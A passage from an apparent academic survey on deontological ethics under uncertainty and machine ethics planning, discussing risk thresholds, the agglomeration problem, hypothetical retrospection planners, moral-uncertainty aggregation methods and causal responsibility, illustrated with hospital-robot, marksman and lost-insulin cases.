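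The trip has an expected wrongness of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and staying at home has none, so the verdicts approach forbids the trip. On the reasons approach, the reason for the trip has strength 8 and the reason against it has strength 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the nurse may go. This is surely the better answer. The verdicts approach goes wrong because Premise 4 ignores the good that the trip would do in the nine cases out of ten where nothing is wrong with it. Lazar also favours the reasons approach, though he thinks this may surprise people because deontologists are so concerned with which acts are permissible.

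Among the planners described earlier, those that minimise average severity follow the reasons approach. A planner that minimises the probability of any violation relies on verdicts, so it does not account for how much is at stake.

### Absolute prohibitions and small chances

A prohibition is *absolute* if no amount of good can justify violating it. Kant, for example, apparently held that one must not lie even to protect others from harm. Such prohibitions are easy to apply when outcomes are certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that under uncertainty they may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

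Absolute prohibitions are irrelevant if they apply only to acts that are certain to violate them, since hardly any act is, but absurdly demanding if they apply to every act that might. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and even a robot that stands still might trip someone. The natural compromise is to permit an act only if its chance of violating the prohibition is below some threshold, say 0.1. But it is hard to explain why the threshold should be 0.1 rather than 0.11, and using a threshold also leads to paradox.

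Jackson and the philosopher Michael Smith devised the standard example, which Tarsney examines in detail in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who would endanger it. He accepts that he ought to shoot a skier who intends to kill, but he is absolutely forbidden to shoot one who is unaware of the danger. Each skier has a 0.08 chance of being unaware, independent of the other.

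With a threshold of 0.1, the marksman may shoot the first skier and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92² = 0.1536, so he may not shoot both. This is the *agglomeration problem*, in which acts that are permissible singly become impermissible together. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve it. If the marksman could hit both skiers with a single bullet, that shot would have a 0.1536 chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold would forbid it, yet he would be allowed to kill the same two people with two bullets.

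Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 0.08 chance of being wronged, so the marksman may shoot both, however many bullets he uses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person, as they would on a child who plays in the corridor every day. Huemer also objects that this approach favours exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it. For example, it favours a 0.09 risk to each of 100 people, which makes it practically certain that somebody suffers, over a 0.11 risk to one.

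### Deriving a threshold

Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to try to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates the heads ticket, although the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing a dominated option.

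Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He values the game at 20 and painting at 5. As an absolutist, he ranks keeping a promise above all such values and breaking one below them. Let p be the chance that he promised. Painting reaches a given level above 5 and up to 20 only if he promised, which has probability p. The game reaches that level only if he didn't, which has probability 1 − p. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every other level, so it stochastically dominates the game exactly when p is at least 0.5.

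The threshold of 0.5 follows from the structure of the choice. It falls to 0.4 if there is a one-in-three chance that the man's team will lose and spoil his afternoon. But the derivation applies equally to a white lie and a killing, and Tarsney agrees that a judge should not feel free to sentence someone with a 0.49 chance of being innocent. He presents the result as a minimum of caution, to which deontologists may add stricter rules. Those rules would need their own justification.

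A threshold of 0.5 would allow the marksman to shoot both skiers, but only because the probabilities in the example are small. If each skier had a 0.3 chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one was innocent would be 0.51, so the threshold would allow shooting either skier but not both.

Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem with a principle he calls Minimalism, which assesses each choice by its own risks and never assesses several choices by their combined risk. This fits the deontological idea that one must not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. Under Minimalism, the marksman may shoot both skiers. Tarsney says this is also true when a single bullet would hit both, because the marksman still makes two decisions, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement.

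If the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, the principle treats this as a single choice with a 0.1536 chance of killing an innocent person, and he must let twenty people die. So he may kill both skiers together only if he also had the option of killing them one at a time. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but he argues that absolutists must accept some implication of this kind. Suppose it is permissible to run a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, and so may one person a thousand times, or all at once with a thousand buttons, or with one master button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 0.99996. It would be odd to allow this but forbid an act that will certainly kill exactly ten innocent people to save the same ten thousand. Absolutists have to reject one of these steps, and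 Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from pressing the master button as a thousand choices to pressing it as one.

This distinction is especially awkward for plans. A hospital that installs the same plan in all its robots makes one decision about thousands of encounters with children. Under Minimalism, the combined risk would matter only if the hospital could not have decided about each encounter separately, even though that has nothing to do with how many children get hurt.

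### Strict priority and bounded value

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the problem with thresholds is general. No fixed limit on riskiness, whether it applies to a probability or to an average, can always give an answer, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This is because several permissible acts can together be equivalent to a forbidden one. A fixed limit also fails when every option exceeds it. If the robot could only choose between Fast and Slow, a cap of 0.05 on the chance of harm would forbid both and give it no reason to prefer Slow.

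Lee-Stronach shows that rules which compare the available acts can pass these tests. One is *lexicographic priority*, under which the agent first minimises expected wrongdoing and considers other goods only to break ties. It treats the skiers consistently because the marksman shoots neither, however many bullets he has. But he would also shoot neither if the chance of innocence were one in a million, and the robot would wait for every child who had any chance of running at it. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that, under this rule, even the slightest prospect of doing right outweighs any amount of certain good. The rule easily passes his test for permitting risk, because the test requires only that some risky acts be permissible, and the rule permits the least risky act when nothing is safe. It still forbids the drive to the airport if staying at home is even slightly safer.

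He defends this strictness by arguing that doing right is a precondition for the value of doing good. On this view, making a whole society happy by torturing a child has little or no moral value, because the happiness was achieved through torture. This plausibly explains why benefits cannot justify an act that is certain to wrong someone, but it is less convincing when the act only risks wronging someone. If the skier did intend to kill, which is 92% likely, the marksman wrongs nobody, and saving the ten lives keeps its full value.

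Absolutists can be less strict if they cap the total value of doing good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that absolutists can then use ordinary expected utility theory, which maximises average value. Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify killing an innocent person for certain, but a large enough number can justify a risk of just under 10% of doing so.

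The skier case illustrates the drawback. For the total value of lives saved to stay below 100, each further life must eventually add less than the one before. Suppose saving ten people is worth 90 and saving twenty is worth 95. Shooting one skier then has an expected value of 90 − 80 = 10, and shooting both has 95 − 160 = −65. The marksman should therefore shoot one skier and let the other group die, only because he has already saved ten people elsewhere. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) gives a starker example, in which the first life saved is worth a million units and the limit is five million. After five million rescues, one more life is worth less than one unit, so someone who values a dollar at one unit should keep the dollar rather than spend it to save the life.

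### Filtering out risky acts first

Barrington proposes *filtered maximisation*. The agent first rules out any act whose expected duty violation exceeds a limit, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, counting both duties and ordinary benefits. In his example, a killing has a value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so the agent never accepts more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody. A commuter may drive a safe car that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, but not a dangerous one.

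Suppose the limit on expected harm in the corridor is 1. Fast has an expected harm of 2.8, so the robot rules it out. Slow has 0.6 and Wait has 0, so both remain. The robot chooses Slow because its total of 2.6 is lower than Wait's 6. This resembles the method of Svegliato and colleagues, which maximises reward under a moral constraint, but here harm counts again in the second stage. The commuter would therefore choose an even safer car if it had no disadvantages, even though both cars are within the limit.

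Barrington acknowledges that his rule has odd results. In one example, a gun has 100 chambers, one of them loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing kills a woman called Amber, while not firing leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber comes up, firing only frightens her. An absolutist who knew which chamber was next would refuse to fire either way, because it is wrong to kill Amber and pointless to frighten her. Yet if the absolutist doesn't know, the 0.01 risk of killing her can pass the filter, and firing is then the better choice if it prevents enough deaths.

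Jackson's case is no defence here. Jill is right to choose a drug she knows is not the best because neither alternative is best in every state. Not firing, however, is right in every state, so minimising expected wrongness would forbid firing. Barrington's best reply is to change one detail and suppose that the many deaths would follow if a different chamber, number 67, came up and the agent did not fire. The probabilities are the same, but it now seems acceptable to run a 0.01 risk of killing Amber to avoid an equal risk of many deaths. It is difficult to see why the number of the chamber should matter.

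He finds a loophole involving chance harder to excuse. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, firing at Amber is forbidden whatever good might come of it. But an agent could toss several coins and fire only if they all land heads. With enough coins, the chance of killing her is small enough to pass the filter.

Filtered maximisation does not solve the agglomeration problem either. With a limit of 0.1 expected killings of innocent people, the filter allows shooting one skier (0.08) but rules out shooting both with one bullet (0.16). This follows from Lee-Stronach's proof, because the filter is a fixed limit on an average. Barrington also does not say what an agent should do if the filter removes every option, so the rule gives no guidance in the emergencies where it would be most useful.

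### Ignoring negligible risks

Another way to soften strict priority is to let agents disregard very small chances. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) develops an earlier proposal of this kind by Lee-Stronach. Each outcome has a pair of values, the first for lives and the second for lesser matters. A death has the value ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache ⟨0, −1⟩, and the agent compares the second numbers only if the first ones tie. Before calculating, the agent may drop any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, such as one in five million. The agent may then drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, despite a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident.

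The results depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a friend takes a random pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned. The chance of poisoning is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of taking any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million. If we treat each pill as a separate outcome, we can ignore all ten poisonings. By the same reasoning, we can ignore every harmless pill too, so we have no outcomes left to use in the calculation.

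Barrington shows that agreeing on one correct description would not remove the problem. Two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If the second's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. If the threshold for each outcome is a probability of 0.003, the first commander must not fire, but the second may, because her risk is split between two outcomes with a probability of 0.002 each.

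Lee-Stronach's earlier proposal compares each outcome's probability with that of the likeliest outcome, so at least one outcome is never ignored. Smith points out that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the answer. He instead judges whether a risk is negligible by how *abnormal* the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive in a sound car with a sober driver needs an explanation, such as brake failure or somebody running into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no more explanation than picking any other. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the two abnormalities, so dividing an outcome cannot make every part negligible. Smith proves that the results stop changing once the division is fine enough.

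A drawback of Smith's rule is that likelihood no longer determines which risks one may ignore. The rule forbids handing over a random pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned, but it allows the drive, which is a hundred times more likely to kill someone. Smith also accepts that an outcome can be both abnormal and probable, so his rule could permit an agent to ignore a likely death. He leaves this problem unsolved. In practice, one could make the threshold stricter when the stakes are high.

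The method changes little in the corridor case. A child running at the robot would need no special explanation, so the robot could not ignore that possibility, and giving the child's safety strict priority would make it wait every time. The robot could ignore the chance that a well-maintained brake fails, which may be sensible, but this does not answer the hard question about the child.

### The lesser evil as an option

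Premise 5 requires the agent to choose the option with the least expected wrongdoing, and many deontologists think this asks too much. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Gordon-Solmon (2023) reports in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* that many philosophers believe a bystander may divert it. The philosopher Helen Frowe has argued that people are obliged to choose the lesser evil in most such cases, while Gordon-Solmon defends the view that doing so is optional.

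When a good but optional act is available, a rule that minimises expected harm makes it a duty. The verdicts approach avoids this when the outcomes are certain, because both choices are permissible and so have zero wrongness. Under uncertainty it makes the opposite mistake and forbids a good but optional act because of a slight chance that the act is wrong, as the nurse's case shows.

Changing the weights cannot fix this. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Lazar cites, one may play golf instead of saving a drowning child at great personal risk, and one may save the child at that risk instead of keeping an appointment, but one may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. If people had to choose whatever scored highest on one scale, golf would have to score at least as high as the rescue and the rescue at least as high as the appointment, so golf could not be wrong. Lazar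 therefore still weighs reasons by their probability but rejects the requirement to maximise. Horton and Ross make a related proposal about uncertainty over values in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*. An option is permissible if it maximises expected utility according to some set of preferences that the agent may permissibly have, and there can be more than one such set.

Many of these options protect people from having to sacrifice too much. That justification does not apply to a robot, which has no free time to give up. But the bystander's option may also rest on the claims of the person on the other track, who would be safe if nobody intervened. The child in the corridor has a similar claim. Creeping past her exposes her to a 0.1 chance of harm for the patient's benefit, and a hospital might reasonably decline to do that even though Slow has the lower expected violation.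 In the spirit of Frowe's view, the patient can reply that a delay weighted at 6 is too much to impose on him to spare someone else 0.6 in expected harm. Allowing options still does not make every plan permissible, because neither the child nor the patient has a reason to prefer Fast, which has a higher expected harm and a higher total than Slow.

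## Judging plans in hindsight and under several moral theories

When a robot hurts someone, the people responsible have to explain why it acted as it did. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) proposes working out this explanation before making the decision. Computer scientists have turned his proposal into a planning method, which they also use to combine moral theories that disagree.

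### Defending a decision before making it

In hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines each foreseeable course of events that could follow each option. She looks back from the end of each one and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable. An option passes if the answer is yes for every course of events that could follow it. She judges the whole course of events, not just how it ends, and uses only the information and values she has now.

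Judging a plan in hindsight by what the planner knew at the time is different from avoiding regret, whether regret means a feeling or a measured shortfall from the best plan. In Hansson's example, someone declines to invest in a risky company that later booms. He may regret declining, but the decision was still right given what he knew.

When looking back from each imagined outcome, the decision-maker may also appeal to the outcomes that did not happen. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If it never goes off, he can still defend buying it, because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers, but he can point out that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have used up money he needed elsewhere.

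Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends looking for the one in which each option would be hardest to defend. Sometimes no option is defensible in every future. Let f(a, v) be how seriously option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. The decision-maker should then choose the option with the lowest value of

max over v of f(a, v)

This resembles worst-case choice, except that f already takes probabilities into account. A terrible outcome may be fairly easy to defend if it was very unlikely and preventing it would have caused other serious problems.

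In the corridor, Fast is hardest to defend if the child runs at the robot and is badly hurt. The hospital could say that this happens only one time in ten, but creeping past would have greatly reduced the harm with a short delay. Slow is hardest to defend in the same case, although the harm is smaller and the hospital can point to the patient's need. Wait is hardest to defend if the child never moves and the medicine is needlessly late. Fast seems the worst of the three, but choosing between Slow and Wait still requires a moral judgement that the procedure does not settle.

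One objection is that looking back from an imagined future adds nothing, because the decision-maker still has the same information and values. Hansson replies that hindsight makes the possible outcomes more concrete, so people take them more seriously. He supports this claim about human psychology with examples from risk management, not experiments. It does not apply to robots, which will not become more conscientious by imagining an accident. For machines, the case for the method has to rest on the decisions and explanations it produces.

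### From hindsight to a score

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for choosing a single action. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by the same four researchers, extends it to plans with several steps.

The algorithm creates an argument for each plan from each history it could lead to. The argument for plan π from history h is that it was right to use π, which led to h with probability P(h). This argument *attacks* the argument for another plan π′ from history h′ if the answer to both of these *critical questions* is yes:

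1. Did h′ violate a moral theory that h did not violate?
2. Was π′ expected to violate that theory more than π?

For a utilitarian theory, the questions are whether h has higher utility than h′ and whether π has higher expected utility than π′. An attack means that another plan could foreseeably have avoided the violation.

The second question prevents a good decision from being faulted for a bad outcome. Kolker and colleagues use Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, which is worse than an apple. But the toss had better prospects, so the argument for the apple cannot attack the argument for the toss. If the toss wins, the argument for the toss can attack the argument for the apple.

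The planner chooses the plan with the lowest *non-acceptability* score, which is roughly the probability of an outcome in which the plan's argument is attacked. Some plan always has the lowest score, so the planner can always choose one, whereas the fixed moral constraints of Svegliato and colleagues can rule out every plan.

If the only theory is one that maximises expected utility, the method always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. No other plan has better prospects, so nothing can attack it. Every other plan scores above zero because it must have at least one outcome worse than the best plan's best outcome. Hindsight therefore adds an explanation, but it can change the decision only when there are other theories to consider.

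Kolker and colleagues demonstrate this with an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has used other students' records to identify a book that would help. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. If passing is all that matters, the system recommends the book. If the system must also obey a rule against misusing personal data, every outcome of recommending the book comes under attack, which gives that option a score of 1. Recommending nothing comes under attack only when the student fails, which gives it a score of 0.7. The system chooses the option with the lower score and recommends nothing.

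### The lost-insulin case

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* takes its main example from the philosophy of law. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. If he steals it, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16.

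Suppose each death has a utility of −10. The expected utilities are then

Steal: 0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

Wait: 0.16 × 0 + 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

If utilitarianism is the only theory considered, stealing is not open to attack, so it scores 0. Waiting is open to attack whenever Hal dies, because he and Carla might both have lived if he had stolen the insulin. Waiting therefore scores 0.84, and Hal should steal.

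If we add an absolute rule against stealing and rank it equally with utilitarianism, stealing scores 1, because every outcome of stealing breaks the rule. Waiting never breaks it and still scores 0.84, so Hal should wait. He should still wait even if that gave him only a one-in-a-million chance of survival, because waiting would then score 0.999999. Equal rank therefore does not give the two theories equal influence, because an absolute rule adds a full point to any plan that is certain to break it, while a very likely death adds slightly less.

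The paper defines the score in two ways that it calls equivalent, but they are different. In words, the score is the probability of reaching an outcome that is open to attack, for each moral theory. The formula is

N(π) = Σ P(h) · |X(π, h)|, summing over the histories h of plan π

where X(π, h) is the set of all attacks on the argument for π from h. This counts every attacking argument separately. Waiting has three histories, in which Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second hour or survives. Each of them attacks every outcome of stealing, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3, not 1. If we treat the two histories in which Hal dies as one, the score falls to 2, although nothing about the decision has changed. The version in words does not have this problem. Both versions tell Hal to wait, but in other cases they could lead to different choices.

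### Ranking theories in the corridor

The planner also lets designers rank the theories, with ties allowed. A lower-ranked theory then cannot produce an attack on a plan if that plan is better than the attacker's under a higher-ranked theory. The ranking applies to whole theories, not to norms within one theory.

In the corridor example, much depends on this choice. The scores below follow the definition given in words, so they add up the probabilities for each theory.

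| Theories used | Fast | Slow | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theory that adds harm and delay | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Slow |
| Separate theories of harm and delay, equally ranked | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1 | Fast |
| Separate theories, harm ranked first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | Wait |

The second row is worrying because its scores don't reflect how badly Fast hurts the child when things go wrong. They equal the average number of norms each plan breaks, which has the same defect.

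Hansson's own rule does not have this defect, because it limits how indefensible a plan can be in any single outcome. Adding up probabilities makes the method easier to automate but removes the limit that would protect the child. In the second row, the paper's formula also reverses the order of Slow and Wait, scoring Slow 3.3 and Wait 6, although Fast still has the lowest score, at 1.6.

### A larger version of the insulin case

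One test of the planner uses a longer version of the case, with invented probabilities. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, and each step lasts ten minutes. Without insulin, he has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step, so his chance of surviving the whole wait is about one in 90 million. If he sets out for Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step once her insulin is gone. Hal can also leave her money, and a large payment has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost.

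The problem has 286 *state-time pairs*, each a situation at a particular step. The planner first searches for plans that no other plan beats on every moral consideration and then compares their histories using the critical questions. In most runs, it found eight such plans. The table shows its choices for different sets of theories.

| Theories used | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equally ranked | Steal | 0.109 |
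| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Both, plus a rule against stealing, all equally ranked | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a rule allowing theft with compensation | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

From these scores, the program seems to add up probabilities for each theory, as the definition in words suggests. The rule against stealing adds 0.128, which is 0.8 × 0.4², the chance that Hal avoids being caught and survives the two steps he needs to reach the insulin. The compensation rule adds 0.038, because even the larger payment falls short in 30% of those cases. The paper lists Carla's welfare at a lower rank in the last run, but the score of 0.147 fits only if it ranked equally with Hal's.

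The researchers' definitions imply that the first score of 0.109 comes from attacks based on Carla's welfare, in the outcomes where she dies. The researchers suggest that it probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. However, no other plan gives Hal better prospects, so his welfare cannot produce an attack on this one.

In the small case, the rule against stealing made Hal wait, but here he sets out to steal despite the rule. Stealing looks better because he usually dies or gets caught first, and the planner penalises only the 12.8% of cases in which he takes the insulin. Waiting scores almost 1 because he nearly always dies. It seems odd that a plan to break a rule should become more acceptable because it will probably fail.

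The planner took less than a tenth of a second per run, but larger problems would be much harder because it compares the histories of every plan with those of every other plan. The researchers expect its time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. To reduce the computation, they suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling histories at random.

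Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their planner judges each history only from its end, whereas Hansson would include viewpoints along the way. Someone whom the agent hurts and later compensates might therefore appear never to have had a complaint. They add that combining incompatible theories can produce a decision with the disadvantages of each.

### Choosing between moral theories

Hal's choice depends on whether utilitarianism or the rule against stealing is correct, and he may not know. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to a seventeenth-century dispute between theologians. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least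 as probable as the one forbidding it.

Some philosophers argue that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what people ought to do. They hold that people ought to follow the true moral principles whether or not they believe them, and that ignorance of those principles is no excuse. This may be a reasonable view about blame, but it doesn't help a designer who has to program the robot without knowing which principles are true.

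Most other proposals start from *credences*, which are degrees of confidence in each theory that add up to 1. The simplest is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but this ignores the stakes. Someone who is 51% sure that an animal has no moral standing would be permitted to torture it for a trivial benefit. The result also depends on how we count theories. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.08 in each of ten duty-based theories. Under this rule, the person has to follow utilitarianism even though all ten duty-based theories recommend the same act.

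*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* takes the stakes into account. Let c(t) be the credence in theory t, and let t(a) be how strongly t supports act a. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ c(t) · t(a), summing over all theories t

Van de Poel applies this to a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. The numbers are invented, and the credence in each theory is in brackets.

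| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown wins, but only if a point means the same in every column. If we doubled all the libertarian numbers, that theory's ranking of the options would stay the same, but having no lockdown would win with 38. We can't determine from the theories themselves which set of numbers is right. Philosophers call this the *problem of intertheoretic comparisons*.

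One response is to rescale the theories so that each has the same gap between its best and worst available options. The encyclopedia's objection is that the exchange rate between two theories then changes from one decision to the next. This can lead to a series of choices that is worse under every theory than some alternative.

Voting methods avoid some of these difficulties by using only the order in which each theory ranks the options. Under the *Borda count*, an option gets one point from a theory that ranks it last, two from a theory that ranks it second to last, and so on. Each theory's points are then weighted by the credence given to that theory. A partial lockdown wins with 2.3 points, ahead of 2.0 for a full lockdown and 1.7 for none. But the Borda count ignores how strongly each theory supports an option, and van de Poel argues that adding the points still assumes that a place in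 one theory's ranking is worth the same as a place in another's.

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman brought voting among moral theories into reinforcement learning. Their system gives each theory a limited budget of votes at each step, which the theory learns to allocate. The budget prevents a theory from dominating merely because it uses large numbers. But the system represents theories only through utilities, and Kolker and colleagues note that it has difficulty comparing theories that score acts with theories that only permit or forbid them.

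Van de Poel tries several other methods on the same example, and every option wins under at least one of them.

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | Full lockdown |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Full lockdown |
| Borda count | Partial lockdown |
| Choose the option that loses no pairwise vote | Partial lockdown |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | None or full (tie) |
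| Choose the option whose lowest score is highest | No lockdown |

If we are uncertain which theory is right, we are therefore also uncertain which method to use. We could assign credences to the methods too, but we would then need a method for combining those. The encyclopedia reports a proof that, under moderately strong assumptions, the methods eventually agree if we repeat this enough times. The proof is of little use to a designer who cannot tell whether the assumptions hold.

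Van de Poel objects to expected choiceworthiness mainly because it produces decisions nobody can properly justify. A government that closes schools owes people reasons they can assess, and a numerical score is not such a reason. He prefers deliberation, and suggests using hypothetical retrospection to look for a decision that is acceptable in every outcome according to every credible theory. When there is no such decision, he says, one might look for the least unacceptable. But that seems to require comparing how serious the violations are under different theories, which he wanted to avoid.

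### When the weights depend on the situation

The methods so far give each theory a single credence that applies to every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should also depend on the situation. A theory that requires long calculations deserves less weight when the agent has little time or computing power, and its weight may also differ from one option to another.

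In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either a stock of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism evaluates each act by calculating its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism uses moral rules where they exist and calculated consequences where they do not. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient, but the value of the insulin has to be calculated.

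The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Its calculations are unreliable, so it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on them. It then rescales the credences for each room so that they add up to 1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
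| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rely on calculation for the left room, so the reductions cancel out and the credences stay the same. Only act utilitarianism relies on it for the right room, so nearly all the weight moves to two-level utilitarianism. The robot chooses the right room, although both theories favour the left.

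This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same violation can arise with any method that meets two conditions. First, the situation must be able to shift the credences to any values, separately for each option. Second, whenever one theory scores option *a* higher than some theory scores option *b*, there must be credences that make *a* win. Multiplying the credences, as the robot does, meets the first condition, and so does a more cautious adjustment that uses the lowest of the relevant weights. Expected choiceworthiness meets the second.

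They argue that the result is a version of *Simpson's paradox* rather than a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few applicants. Similarly, the robot judges the left room mostly by a theory that gives low scores and the right room mostly by one that gives high scores.

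The Berkeley comparison explains the reversal but does not justify acting on it. Berkeley's overall figures were misleading about how departments treated women, and the figures for each department were more informative. By analogy, we should trust the theories' separate rankings over the combined one. The left room scores one point higher than the right under each theory, so its combined score would also be one point higher whatever the credences, as long as they were the same for both rooms.

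A better defence of the robot's choice is that the theories' agreement means little if both rely on the same bad forecast. The insulin is so valuable only if the blockade continues, and Szabo and Modgil suppose in their original version of the example that a more thorough analysis would have shown the blockade was likely to end soon. But this uncertainty is about what will happen, not about morality, so the robot could include the chance that the blockade ends when it calculates the insulin's value. Both theories would then give the left room a lower score, and if the score fell far enough, both would favour saving the patient.

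## Planning to avoid responsibility for harm

Hypothetical retrospection evaluates a plan by how well the agent could defend it afterwards. A narrower test is based only on the agent's part in causing what happened. An agent among unpredictable others often cannot rule out all harm, but it may be able to rule out harm that it could have prevented. Planning researchers have defined several kinds of responsibility in this causal sense, and engineers have based a safety model for self-driving cars on a similar idea.

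### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines three kinds of causal responsibility, including active and passive responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its plan brings the outcome about whatever the others do, and some combination of everyone's plans would have avoided it. The second condition excludes unavoidable outcomes, such as the sunrise. An agent is passively responsible if the outcome happens and the agent could have prevented it by following a different plan while everyone else acted the same way. Let π be the agent's plan, ε the strategy of everyone else and ω the outcome. Passive responsibility means that Play(π, ε) satisfies ω and that Play(π′, ε) does not, for at least one other plan π′.

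In one example, two cars approach a junction and will collide if both drive on. If they do, each car is passively responsible for the collision because it could have waited, but neither is actively responsible because the other could also have waited. If one car never moves, it is actively responsible for its failure to cross.

Neither definition works well when more agents help cause an outcome than are needed. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because his push alone would not have moved the car, and none is passively responsible, because the car would have gone over without him. Parker and colleagues therefore add *contributive responsibility*. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose plans together guarantee the outcome, while the plans of the group's other members do not. Each man forms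 such a group with one of the others, so all three are contributively responsible. Whenever an avoidable outcome happens, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

All three notions are about causes and don't determine who deserves blame. For example, a child who runs into a robot is passively responsible for the collision because she could have stood still. Parker and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires the agent to have known what its actions would or could lead to. They don't define moral responsibility further because philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

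In the corridor, Slow and Wait make the robot actively responsible for a late delivery, because the medicine is late whatever the child does. Fast doesn't make it actively responsible for any violation, because the child may stay put. A robot that avoided only active responsibility would therefore drive through at full speed. Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding. If the child wanders or runs and the robot harms her by driving fast, it is passively responsible, because waiting would have kept her safe.

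### Anticipating blame

Assigning responsibility after the event requires knowing what everybody did. A planner doesn't know this yet, but it can work out whether a plan might leave it responsible. An agent *anticipates* responsibility for an outcome under plan π if the others could act in a way that would make the agent responsible for that outcome.

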